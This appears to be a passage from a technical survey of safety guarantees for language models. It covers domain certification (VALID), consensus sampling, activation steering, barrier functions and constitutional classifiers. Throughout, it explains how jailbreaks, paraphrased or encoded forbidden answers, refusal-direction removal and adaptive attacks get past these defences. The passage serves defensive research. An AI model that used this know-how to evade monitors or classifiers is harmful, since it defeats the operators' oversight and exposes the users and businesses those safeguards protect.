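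Sorting replies by whether they are harmful would not be enough anyway, because the harm can depend on the conversation. "Yes, of course" is a fine answer to "Are you open on Saturday?" but a costly one to "Will you refund my £35?" A specification that covers only the output has to treat both the same way. One that also covered the question would need an exact definition of a refund request, which is just as hard to write.

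Masking can perfectly enforce a ban on particular strings. But if "refund" is banned, the model can still output a promise of a refund in other words, in another language, or in a simple code that the reader can decode.

A strict format still leaves room for free text if any part of it accepts arbitrary words. In another experiment by Nagy and colleagues, the model had to rewrite short programs in a small language with a simple grammar. CodeLlama-7B instead introduced its answer with an English sentence, which the grammar accepted as a series of function calls because any word could be a function name. With the grammar alone, the model produced no correct programs in 50 runs. When the decoder also required the output to be equivalent to the original program, it produced 43. That constraint worked because equivalence to a given program has a formal definition. Harm does not, so an output can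 satisfy its specification and still be malicious.

Rejection sampling against a second model needs no grammar, but it limits how probable an answer is and doesn't define which answers are harmful. If the bank wants to be certain that its assistant never promises a refund, it can have staff write a few hundred messages, check that none of them could amount to a promise in any conversation, and use masking to restrict the assistant to that list. The guarantee would then cover refund promises themselves, as far as the staff's judgment is right, but the assistant couldn't answer any question the staff hadn't anticipated.

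## Bounds on an output's probability that hold for every prompt

Domain certification, a method from Emde and colleagues, would let the bank's assistant write freely, without a list of approved messages. A check on each finished answer caps the probability of any particular forbidden answer, whatever the prompt. Because the cap is above zero, this guarantee is in the second of the five grades.

The aim is to keep an assistant on its topic. People may try to use a company's chatbot as a free general-purpose model, or to make it write something embarrassing. Emde and colleagues mention a supermarket's meal planner that made the news for suggesting toxic recipes to people who entered toxic ingredients.

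### Atomic and domain certificates

Let $M(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the system returns exactly the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. An atomic certificate for $y$ is a number $\epsilon_y$ such that

$$\text{for every prompt } x:\quad M(y\mid x)\le\epsilon_y .$$

Let $F$ be the set of forbidden answers. A domain certificate is a single number $\epsilon$ that works for all of them:

$$\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every } y\in F:\quad M(y\mid x)\le\epsilon .$$

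The forbidden answer with the weakest atomic certificate therefore determines $\epsilon$.

The operator decides what belongs in $F$. Emde and colleagues suggest asking whether an attacker would want the answer and whether it could hurt anyone. "The sky is blue", repeated several times, is off topic for a medical assistant, but the operator can leave it out of $F$ because nobody would want it and it does no harm. Advice on tax fraud belongs in $F$. A love poem might too, since many requests for poems would cost the operator money.

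### How VALID works

The method that produces these certificates is called VALID. It uses a capable model $L$ and a much smaller guide model $G$, which the operator trains only on permitted material. The bank might use several years of its staff's replies to customers. $G(y)$ is the probability that the guide would write $y$ without having seen any prompt. For each prompt $x$, VALID does the following:

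1. $L$ draws an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, with probability $L(y\mid x)$.
2. The guide computes $G(y)$.
3. VALID returns $y$ if $\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN$, where $k$ is a threshold that the operator sets.
4. Otherwise it discards $y$ and goes back to step 1. After $T$ rejections it abstains.

An answer passes if $L$ gave its tokens, on average, at most $2^k$ times the probability that $G$ gave them.

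The proof of the bound is short. If $L(y\mid x)$ is greater than $2^{kN}G(y)$, VALID always rejects $y$, so $M(y\mid x)=0$. If it isn't, the chance that VALID draws and returns $y$ in any one round is at most $L(y\mid x)$, which is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. There are at most $T$ rounds, so in both cases

$$M(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y).$$

The prompt $x$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, because the guide never receives it and the operator fixes $k$ and $T$ in advance. The bound therefore holds for every prompt, unlike certificates that hold only within a radius, and even against an attacker who knows both models' weights. It assumes that the software computes $L(y\mid x)$ with the same temperature and other settings it uses to draw the answer.

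Suppose an answer has 50 tokens, with $k=5$ and $T=1$. If the guide gives the tokens a (geometric) mean probability of $2^{-6}$, then $G(y)=2^{-300}$ and the bound is $2^{250-300}=2^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$. If the mean is $2^{-4}$, then $G(y)=2^{-200}$ and the bound is $2^{50}$, which is vacuous. The bound equals 1 when the mean is $2^{-k}$, here about 3%. As answers get longer, the bound tightens if the mean is below this value and loosens if it is above.

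The more probable a prompt makes a forbidden answer under $L$, the larger the ratio in step 3, and the more likely VALID is to reject the answer. An attacker who wants one exact answer therefore has to keep its probability under the cap. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". If a user tells the model to repeat the sentence, $L$ gives it a high probability and VALID may reject it. If the user asks which animal drinks milk, $L$ gives the same sentence a lower probability, and it may pass.

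### The experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. In the medical test, $L$ was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters, about a fortieth as many as $L$. They trained the guide from scratch on about 200,000 questions and answers from the medical-research dataset PubMedQA. They then trained it on answers that $L$ wrote to such questions. The forbidden answers were replies to general-knowledge questions.

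With the threshold set to give a false refusal rate of 10%, 95% of the forbidden answers in each of the three domains had an atomic certificate below $10^{-10}$. A domain certificate is harder to get because it must also cover the other 5%. For the medical assistant, a domain certificate of $10^{-5}$ came with a false refusal rate of 15%. Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved false refusals at most thresholds and loosened the bound only by a factor of five.

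On the PubMedQA benchmark, the model scored 73.4% without VALID, 66.7% with a certificate of $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% with one of $10^{-10}$. An answer counted as correct only if $L$ chose the right option and VALID accepted a reference answer written out in full, so the benchmark didn't test answers that the combined system wrote itself. Scores were much lower on medical questions from MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, at 37.1% with $\epsilon=1$, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% with $10^{-10}$. Emde and colleagues attribute this to the guide's training data, which had a different style. Similarly, if a bank trained its guide on letters, the guide might reject chat messages.

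### One string or the whole set

An atomic certificate covers one exact string, but a refund promise can take many forms. Suppose a prompt gets $L$ to promise a refund in 50 tokens, and $L$ chooses between two equally likely tokens at each step. There are $2^{50}$ versions of the promise, each with probability $2^{-50}$. If the guide's mean token probability is $2^{-6}$ for every version and $k=5$, they all just pass the test in step 3. The assistant then promises a refund every time, even though every atomic certificate of $2^{-50}$ is still true.

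The certificate therefore stops an attacker from reliably getting a forbidden answer in particular words. This is useful when the exact words matter, as with a passage copied from a novel, and Emde and colleagues adapted VALID from a method for preventing copyright violations. It is less useful to the bank, which is liable for a promise in any wording.

Long strings have low probabilities even without a safeguard. The test answers for Shakespeare and the news were 128 tokens long, and a model that gives each token a probability of 80% gives the whole text a probability below $10^{-12}$. VALID adds a guarantee that no prompt can raise the text's probability above the cap.

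A guide can produce tight certificates even if it contains no information about the domain. Suppose $G$ picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and the operator sets $k=\log_2 V-1$. The bound is then $T\cdot 2^{-N}$ for every string. With $T=1$, every 50-token answer has a certificate of $2^{-50}$, whether it is permitted or forbidden. A small $\epsilon$ is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the guide distinguishes permitted answers from forbidden ones. Emde and colleagues provide some evidence of this, since their certificates were much tighter for forbidden answers than for permitted ones, though the gap was smaller in the medical test.

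A more direct check is to measure how often off-topic answers get through. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran VALID with its published medical guide on answers written by Llama-3-8B. At a threshold that refused 9.4% of medical answers, 9.5% of off-topic answers passed, even without an attack. This is an error rate on a fixed distribution, and the certificates put no useful limit on it.

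To limit the total probability of all forbidden answers, one would have to add up their atomic bounds. For answers of length $N$, the sum is

$$2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(F_N),$$

where $G(F_N)$ is the total probability that the guide gives to forbidden answers of that length. With $N=50$, $k=5$ and $T=1$, the sum is below 1 only if that total is below $2^{-250}$. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable, because $F$ is too large to list and hard to describe precisely.

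A fixed limit $K$ in place of $kN$ would solve part of this problem, because the total probability of a forbidden answer would then be at most $2^K\cdot T\cdot G(F)$, which could be small. But the ratio between the two models' probabilities grows with length even for good answers. In an example from Emde and colleagues, $L$ gives each token of a permitted answer a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives it 0.05. The ratio doubles with every token and reaches $2^{50}$ after 50 tokens. A limit loose enough to accept this answer would be far too loose to constrain short ones. Scaling the limit with length makes VALID usable but gives up a meaningful bound on the total probability of the forbidden set.

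Emde and colleagues also can't check the domain certificate on all of $F$, so they compute $\epsilon$ on a finite sample of forbidden answers. This proves the bound for the sampled strings and only estimates it for the rest. Their target of about $10^{-9}$ is meant to allow one bad reply a year at 10 requests a second, but it applies to each string separately. If $F$ contained 1,000 answers and a prompt could raise all of them to that bound at once, the risk would be $10^{-6}$ per request, or about 315 bad replies a year.

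Other researchers measure the whole set, but not for every prompt. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines a prompt's "harmful reachability" as the total probability of all harmful continuations up to a given length, and points out that two models that both refuse a request can differ greatly on this measure. Nazeri and colleagues bound this kind of total for one prompt at a time. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper bound on the risk under particular generation settings, using a guardrail model to classify outputs as unsafe.

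### What the guide can't judge

The proof is possible because the guide $G$ doesn't take the prompt as input, but this also prevents $G$ from assessing whether an answer fits its question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that answers "Once a year". This is a good answer to a question about how often a tax report is due and a bad one to a question about how often to shower, but $G$ gives it the same probability in both cases. They suggest training $L$ to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, which would help with ordinary users, but an attacker could ask for a short answer instead.

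The bound is weak for short answers, such as "Yes, you'll get your £35 back" (about 10 tokens), because it has few tokens over which to shrink. Emde and colleagues left answers of fewer than 10 tokens out of their medical analysis, partly because many of them could belong to either domain.

The bound is also loose for answers that mix forbidden and permitted text. With $k=5$ and $T=1$, the bound is $2^{-140}$ for a forbidden passage of 20 tokens whose mean probability under the guide is $2^{-12}$. If the same passage appears in an answer with 180 permitted tokens whose mean probability is $2^{-3}$, the bound for the whole answer is $2^{220}$.

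A small guide may also fail to tell a statement from its opposite. Emde and colleagues write that VALID is probably incapable of "*aligning* the model, rather than *shushing* it". Zhang and colleagues tested VALID on medical answers that argued convincingly for a wrong conclusion. Its score ranked a false answer as more suspicious than a true one about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also embedded 100 maths problems in medical stories, and VALID missed 14% of them at a threshold that refused 17% of genuine medical answers.

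The bank's refund rule has the same difficulty. Bank staff grant refunds, so their letters contain sentences like "we will return your £35 on Friday", and a guide trained on those letters would assign that sentence a fairly high probability. VALID could make it hard to extract a particular piece of malware from the bank's assistant, but it would do little to stop the assistant from promising refunds.

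### Could a general-purpose assistant have a guide?

A guide for a general-purpose assistant would have to assign high probability to nearly every acceptable answer, on any subject, and very low probability to dangerous ones. An ordinary language model doesn't do this. When Zhang and colleagues used a general Llama model with one billion parameters as the guide for medical questions, its score ranked an off-topic answer as more suspicious than a medical one only 29% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

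They then trained the same model on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-topic ones, some of them from real chats. The best version, PRISM-BC, uses a classifier that scores whole answers as its guide. On PubMedQA, PRISM-BC reached 72.4% with certificates of both $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-10}$, compared with 72.5% for the unconstrained model. VALID reached 31.8% and 0.4% respectively in the same test, far below the figures that Emde and colleagues had reported. The difference probably comes from the forbidden answers, since a few to which the guide assigns high probability are enough to force a much stricter threshold. On one set of real conversations, VALID had to refuse more than half of the permitted answers before its domain certificate gave a nontrivial bound.

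The proof requires only a positive number that doesn't depend on the prompt, so a classifier's score can replace $G(y)$. But these scores don't add up to 1 over all answers, so they can't give a bound on the whole set. A tight certificate also doesn't show that the classifier is right. On Llama's answers, PRISM-BC missed 1.5% of the off-topic ones and refused 8.6% of the medical ones. Unlike the original guide, it also needs examples of what to forbid.

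Copyright is the one area where researchers have built a general-purpose reference model. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), He, Hayase and colleagues trained a model called TinyComma only on public-domain and openly licensed text, on any subject. Their method blends its token probabilities with those of a stronger model, and closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the two models. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) bases a legal definition on a similar comparison with a model that had no access to the protected works. This approach works because each document has a licence, so developers can sort the training data without interpreting it. Documents have no comparable label for danger. A reference model trained on no chemistry would assign low probability to good chemistry answers, while one trained on enough chemistry to make those answers likely might also make some dangerous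 answers likely.

For every prompt, the guarantee from He and colleagues caps the log ratio between the system's probability for an answer and the safe model's, averaged over the whole distribution of answers, at a budget of $K$. This is weaker than a cap on every answer's ratio. If the safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a bad answer and the budget is 10 bits, the system could still have a chance of about 37% under the guarantee. The safe model also reads the prompt, so an attacker may be able to raise its one-in-a-billion chance.

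*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a stronger bound on the whole set by comparing several models. In each round, the algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. If it accepts no answer in $R$ rounds, it abstains. For every possible set of unsafe answers, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, and nobody has to define the set or know which models are safe. If two of three models each have a risk of one in a million on some prompt, ten rounds give a bound of one in 100,000, even if the third model is malicious.

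The safe models receive the same prompt, so a jailbreak can raise their risk too. If it raises the risk of both to 50%, the bound becomes 500%, which guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues accept that jailbreaks often work across many models, and expect their method to be more useful against a backdoor planted in one model. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the algorithm to exclude models it identifies as unsafe for a particular task, but this wouldn't help if the jailbreak worked on all of them.

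The algorithm also requires the safe models to give similar probabilities to the same answers. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20%, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$, which is about 35% for ten rounds. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may shrink exponentially as answers get longer, so the method suits a yes-or-no decision much better than a letter to a customer.

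## Activation interventions: guarantees about internal states

Researchers can prove exact statements about the vectors that an activation intervention edits, and some of these hold for every prompt. It is difficult to use such statements to prove anything about the text the model generates.

### Finding a direction

To find a direction, the operator picks a layer, runs the model on two contrasting sets of examples, such as requests it should refuse and requests it should answer, and subtracts the average activation for one set from the average for the other. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used 256 pairs of prompts to find a "refusal direction". When they trained the same base model to refuse in three different ways, they got three different directions, so an operator should find the direction again whenever the developer retrains the model.

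Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation in the bank's model is only two numbers. Activations average (4, 5) for replies that make a commitment and (1, 1) for other replies. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The component of an activation $h$ along $v$ is the dot product $v\cdot h$. For $h=(2,1)$ it is $0.6\times2+0.8\times1=2$.

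The simplest edit adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h+\alpha v .$$

Steering changes the component by exactly $\alpha$. With $\alpha=-3$, the activation (2, 1) becomes (0.2, −1.4), and its component falls from 2 to −1. Because the shift is the same for every input, the result depends on the starting component. If an attacker's message produces a component of 10, steering reduces it to 7, which is still far above what an ordinary message produces without steering.

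The other basic edit removes the component:

$$h' = h-v\,(v\cdot h).$$

Here (2, 1) becomes $(2,1)-2\times(0.6,0.8)=(0.8,\,-0.6)$, whose component along $v$ is $0.48-0.48=0$. The same happens for any activation, because $v\cdot v=1$ and therefore

$$v\cdot h' = v\cdot h-(v\cdot v)(v\cdot h)=0 .$$

The guarantee is that the activation has no component along $v$ at the point of the edit. The proof makes no assumption about the prompt, so it covers an attacker who knows both $v$ and the weights. Apart from rounding errors, this guarantee is in the top grade, with $\delta=0$.

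### What removing a component leaves open

An attacker can use directions other than $v$. Suppose a later layer makes a refund promise more likely in proportion to the first number in the activation, which is 0.8 for the ordinary message after the edit. Suppose also that an attacker finds a message with the activation (10, −5). Its component along $v$ is also 2, and the edit turns it into (8.8, −6.6). Both edited activations have a component of exactly zero along $v$, but the attacker's gives the later layer a signal 11 times as strong.

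A later layer can also restore the component. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so if the next layer adds (3, 4), the component is 5 again. The operator can repeat the removal after every layer, but the model can still use the other directions. No edit to the activations can bring a token's probability to zero either. The edit therefore guarantees an exact property of a vector, but the operator can only learn how it affects the model's behaviour by measuring it.

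An edit that satisfies $v\cdot h'=0$ can make a model safer or less safe. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, satisfied this equation by removing the refusal direction from two models, then gave the models harmful requests. The share of unsafe answers rose from 2.5% to 50.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.5% to 41.5% for Falcon-Mamba-7B.

An internal quantity that closely tracks whether a prompt is harmful may not affect the model's behaviour. Bosco and Srinivasan found a quantity in Falcon-Mamba from which a simple classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. They then held it constant, which removed all the information in it. The model refused 22 of 24 harmful requests before the change and 23 afterwards, probably because the same information reached the later layers by other routes.

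### Adding the refusal direction when a detector fires

Adding the refusal direction for every prompt makes a model refuse honest users too. In one of Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, it made Falcon-Mamba refuse 86% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous. They therefore added the direction only when a small classifier run on the activations flagged the prompt. With this gate, the false refusal rate was 12%, the same as with no defence.

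On a fixed jailbreak, the gate cut attack success from 98.0% to 5.0%, or to 3.3% when the researchers pooled three runs. It cut the success of a string of characters found by optimisation from 97.5% to 6.5%. The researchers seem to have optimised this string on the undefended model. If so, the result is weak evidence about how well the gate works against an attacker who knows about it.

In two further, adaptive tests, the researchers optimised the attack with the gate running. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector still flagged all 100 prompts and attack success stayed at 1.0%. On Mistral-7B, which uses the standard transformer architecture, attack success rose from 3.7% to 15.3%. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute the increase to prompts that evaded the detector, and accept that an attacker who evades it faces the undefended model. On a third model, a published jailbreak unrelated to the gate reduced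 the detection rate from 100% to zero.

The steering may have added no protection. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the gate with a system that used the same detector but returned a fixed refusal message. Both stopped every attack in that comparison. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the gate wrongly refused 46.3% and the fixed-message system 47.5%. Bosco and Srinivasan present the gate as a way to study where refusal happens in a model, and do not claim that it is the better defence.

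An edit can have its intended effect on the model's state and still fail to control the text, as role-play jailbreaks show. On Falcon-Mamba, the gate reduced their success rate only from 81.5% to 30.0%. With the gate, 169 of 200 replies opened with a disclaimer typical of a refusal, compared with 13 without it, but in 28 replies the model gave the disclaimer and then complied. On Mistral-7B, steering toward refusal raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%.

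### Steering that weakens other safeguards

Developers may also want to steer a model away from refusal if it turns down too many harmless requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé tested five methods of doing this on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They adapted the methods to preserve refusals of harmful requests, for example by including such refusals among the training examples.

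Steering that passed the usual tests still weakened resistance to jailbreaks. With the mean-difference method, Llama-3.1-8B answered 92% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, up from 84% without steering. The share of safe responses to openly harmful requests fell from 97% to 93%, which was not a statistically significant change. When published jailbreak text was placed before the harmful requests, the share of safe responses was 55% without steering and 27% with it. The same method reduced jailbreak resistance by 15 or 16 percentage points on the other three models.

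This static test applied each of 25 existing jailbreaks to 100 requests. Attackers who designed their inputs for the steered models would have done at least as well, so the test shows that steering did damage but not how much.

Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation based on a two-dimensional plot of the activations, in which a jailbreak moves a harmful request toward the region of harmless ones. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region then also makes it more willing to answer the disguised request. So if the bank's provider steered the assistant to stop refusing ordinary questions about fees, a test with openly hostile messages might miss the new weakness to disguised ones.

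### AlphaSteer's guarantee for harmless prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, try to avoid side effects on harmless prompts by making the added vector depend on the activation:

$$h' = h+\lambda\,\Delta h ,$$

where $\Delta$ is a matrix learned from examples and $\lambda$ sets the strength. They collect the activations of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and require

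$$\Delta H_b=0 .$$

The rows of $\Delta$ must lie in the null space of $H_b$. The added vector is then zero for every harmless prompt in the sample, so the activation doesn't change. Any activation that is a weighted sum of those in the sample is also unchanged.

No such equation holds for hostile prompts. Sheng and colleagues use regression to choose a $\Delta$ that satisfies the constraint and maps the activations of known hostile prompts close to the refusal vector $r$. How well this works on a new hostile prompt depends on how closely its activation resembles those of the known prompts.

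A two-dimensional example shows the consequence. Suppose the harmless activations all lie on the horizontal axis, at points like (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the known hostile ones are near (2, 1). Under the constraint, the output of $\Delta$ can't depend on the first coordinate, so the fitted edit adds the refusal vector $r$ multiplied by the second coordinate. A hostile prompt at (2, 1) gets the whole vector. If an attacker rewords the prompt so that its activation is (4, 0.1), it gets a tenth of the vector. At (4, 0) it gets nothing, because the equation that protects harmless prompts also guarantees that the defence has no effect on a hostile prompt there. The movement that Goyal and Daumé observed suggests that existing jailbreaks already push activations in roughly this direction, though a two-dimensional plot can't show how far.

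The guarantee for harmless prompts is also only approximate in practice. Real activations vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so a large sample may leave no null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions with the least variation as if they had none.

Against seven existing kinds of jailbreak, AlphaSteer raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B resisted from 20.6% to 97.3%, while the model's average score on four tests of usefulness fell only from 77.6% to 75.9%. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt stopped all the jailbreaks but reduced the usefulness score to 19.7%, a loss AlphaSteer was designed to avoid. It was less reliable on Llama-3.1-8B, where one kind of jailbreak still succeeded 37% of the time. The seven attacks were not designed to exploit the null space, so the results don't show how hard it would be for an attacker to reach it.

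### Barrier functions

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, has a method for proving that a moving system stays within safe limits. Engineers describe the safe states with a barrier function $b$, which is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. They then require the controller to satisfy

$$\frac{db}{dt}\ge -\gamma\,b ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant.

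For example, let $b$ be a car's distance from the vehicle in front, minus 10 metres. With $\gamma=0.5$ per second, a car with 20 metres to spare may close the gap at up to 10 metres per second, a car with 2 metres to spare may close it at up to 1 metre per second, and a car with nothing to spare may not get any closer. A car that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it. The controller lets the driver do anything that satisfies the condition and otherwise makes the smallest correction that restores it. The proof requires an exact definition of the safe set, an accurate model of how the car moves, and brakes strong enough to carry out the correction.

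For a language model, nobody has an exact definition of the safe set or a simple law of motion. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduces BarrierSteer, a method that learns the safe set from examples. The researchers collect replies labelled safe or unsafe, give each token's activation its reply's label, and train a small neural network $b$ to be positive on safe activations and negative on unsafe ones.

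While the model writes, they treat the change in activation from one token to the next, $u_0=h_t-h_{t-1}$, as the movement of the system. BarrierSteer replaces it with the nearest $u$ that satisfies

$$\nabla b(h_t)\cdot u+\gamma\,b(h_t)\ge 0 ,$$

where the gradient $\nabla b$ points in the direction in which $b$ rises fastest. With a single barrier, the solution is

$$u=u_0+\max\!\left(0,\ -\frac{\nabla b\cdot u_0+\gamma b}{\|\nabla b\|^2}\right)\nabla b .$$

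If the original movement already satisfies the condition, the second term is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, the edit pushes the activation toward the learned safe set, just far enough to meet the condition. The edit's direction and size depend on the current activation, unlike those of the two basic edits.

Tran and colleagues prove that the corrected movement satisfies the condition. They also prove that a safe state stays safe and an unsafe one moves toward the safe set, but only under a simplified model of how activations change over one step. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the value in their main experiments, the theorem implies only that a violation shrinks by about 1% per step. They acknowledge that the activation may still be outside the safe set after a correction.

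BarrierSteer does not provide a worst-case safety guarantee, according to its paper, for two reasons. First, the training data are finite, while the number of possible replies and activations is enormous, so a learned barrier can't certify all of them. Second, even if the barrier classifies an activation as safe, the later layers and the choice of tokens can still produce unsafe text. BarrierSteer edits layer 20, and about half of Gemma-2-9B's layers come after that.

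### How BarrierSteer performed

Tran and colleagues compared BarrierSteer with the two basic edits. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the average success rate of nine standard attacks, and the second is the success rate of an attack they optimised against the model while the defence was running.

| Model | No defence | Adding a vector | Removing a component | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
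| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% / 70.0% | 19.0% / 62.0% | 13.6% / 32.0% | 0.0% / 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% / 74.0% | 51.3% / 78.0% | 51.8% / 80.0% | 0.8% / 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% / 72.0% | 6.5% / 70.0% | 3.2% / 80.0% | 1.3% / 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% / 62.0% | 19.1% / 58.0% | 17.0% / 60.0% | 0.7% / 24.8% |

BarrierSteer nearly eliminated the standard attacks, but the researchers had trained its barrier on the same nine attack methods, and only the harmful requests were new. The adaptive attack, which was not in the training data, succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, where the standard attacks never succeeded. The 53% figure varied widely between training runs. Removing a component did better against the adaptive attack on this model, but it raised the false refusal rate from 28% to 43% and reduced the score on a maths test from 74% to 50%.

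A larger $\gamma$ gives more protection but makes the model less useful to honest users. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising it from 0.01 to 0.3 reduced the adaptive attack's success from 24.8% to 1.3%, but also raised the false refusal rate from 29% to 70%. Even at the lower setting, the model's maths score was about half what it was without steering.

This is stronger evidence than most steering studies provide because the test was adaptive, but it used only one attack method on fairly small models. Tran and colleagues call for stronger attacks that account for how the model responds to steering, and they don't consider the method ready for commercial use.

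### "Invariant safety" in a conversation

*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2026) applies barrier functions to whole conversations, in which an attacker may build up to a harmful request through a series of harmless-looking questions. The method filters the user's messages instead of editing the chatbot's activations, so it also works on models whose internals are private.

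They call a chatbot invariantly safe if there is a set $S_I$ of safe replies that no reasonable next message can make it leave. If $Z_k$ is its reply at turn $k$ and $U_{k+1}$ is the next message, the definition requires

$$Z_1,\dots,Z_k\in S_I\ \Rightarrow\ Z_{k+1}\in S_I \quad\text{for every reasonable } U_{k+1}.$$

This is a property of the actual text, and it would be a strong guarantee if someone could prove it for a real chatbot. The theorem instead gives conditions on two neural networks. One represents the conversation as a vector $x_k$ and learns how each message changes it. The other uses this vector and the next message to predict whether the reply will be unsafe. The conditions require the second network to predict a safe reply even for the worst possible message, both at the current turn and at the next one.

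The theorem therefore guarantees the invariance of a prediction about a simulated conversation. Applying it to real replies requires assuming that both networks are accurate. The filter also doesn't search for the worst message. In training, Hu and colleagues assume that existing attack methods produce the worst messages, and in use the filter checks only the message the user has just sent.

The filter reduced ActorAttack's success rate against GPT-4o from 60.0% to 3.5%, Crescendo's from 56.5% to 26.0%, and Opposite-day's from 72.5% to 32.5%. These reductions are useful, but all three rates would have been zero if GPT-4o's real replies had been invariantly safe. The strict setting also blocked many ordinary questions, and Llama-3-8B's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 66% to 47%.

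Some evidence suggests the filter can handle unfamiliar attacks. When Hu and colleagues left ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of the training data, ActorAttack succeeded against Llama-3-8B 17.5% of the time, compared with 42.5% without a filter. Some multi-turn attacks adjust each message to the chatbot's previous reply, but the researchers did not design them to defeat this filter. They warn that attackers may develop methods that defeat it.

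## Output classifiers: measured error rates

An output classifier judges the text that the user will see, so its operator doesn't have to infer behaviour from the model's internal states. But nobody has proved a useful upper bound that holds for every input on how often a classifier misses harmful text. Developers instead report error rates on fixed collections of text, along with records of failed attacks. These are the two lowest of the five grades.

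### From written rules to a classifier

The bank needs a classifier that can tell a promise of a refund from an explanation of the refund policy. It probably has few real examples of promises extracted by attackers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to train a classifier without them. The developers write a "constitution", a list of principles that defines permitted and forbidden classes of content. For example, recipes for mustard are permitted and recipes for mustard gas are forbidden. A language model then writes many sample prompts and answers for each class. To add variety, the developers translate the samples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They train the classifier on the results and on harmless queries from a contractor, which help limit false refusals.

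When a new kind of attack appears, the developers can amend the constitution and generate new examples. The classifier learns the rules only from examples. If the bank's constitution doesn't mention goodwill payments, the classifier may let them through. It may also let through a promise in Welsh if the language model wrote no examples of one. So the specification gap includes omissions in the rules and in the examples, as well as the classifier's errors on text unlike its training data.

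### Setting the threshold

The classifier gives each reply a score, and the system blocks replies that score above a threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless replies form a bell curve centred on 0 and the scores of refund promises form one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that an attacker finds a way to disguise promises so that they score 2 points lower on average.

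| Threshold | Harmless replies blocked | Ordinary promises missed | Disguised promises missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 5% | 0.9% | 36% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 4.7% | 63% |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 24% | 90% |

Raising the threshold reduces false refusals and increases misses. The attacker's disguise increases the misses but doesn't affect the share of harmless replies blocked.

Claude Fable 5's safeguards held in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Anthropic chose a larger "safety margin" for this model than before, so its classifiers block more harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. Anthropic later loosened the model's biology safeguards. A system can also monitor a prompt, which is a middle option between allowing and blocking it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity prompts into those that Fable 5 should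 allow, monitor or block.

A developer can improve either error rate just by moving the threshold, so a test that reports only one is easy to do well on. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how well models balance the two. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

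Anthropic first tested a prototype in a bounty programme. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, none of the 183 participants found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

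In February 2025, 339 people attacked the system in a week-long public challenge on chemical weapons. Four of them passed all eight levels, all in the last two days, and one used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack in one way, because an automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the answer's instructions.

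### Judging an answer beside its question

The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer, and the second didn't receive the message. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this design. One kind spread a harmful request across a long text so that no part of it looked harmful. The other got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so well that the answer made no sense without the question.

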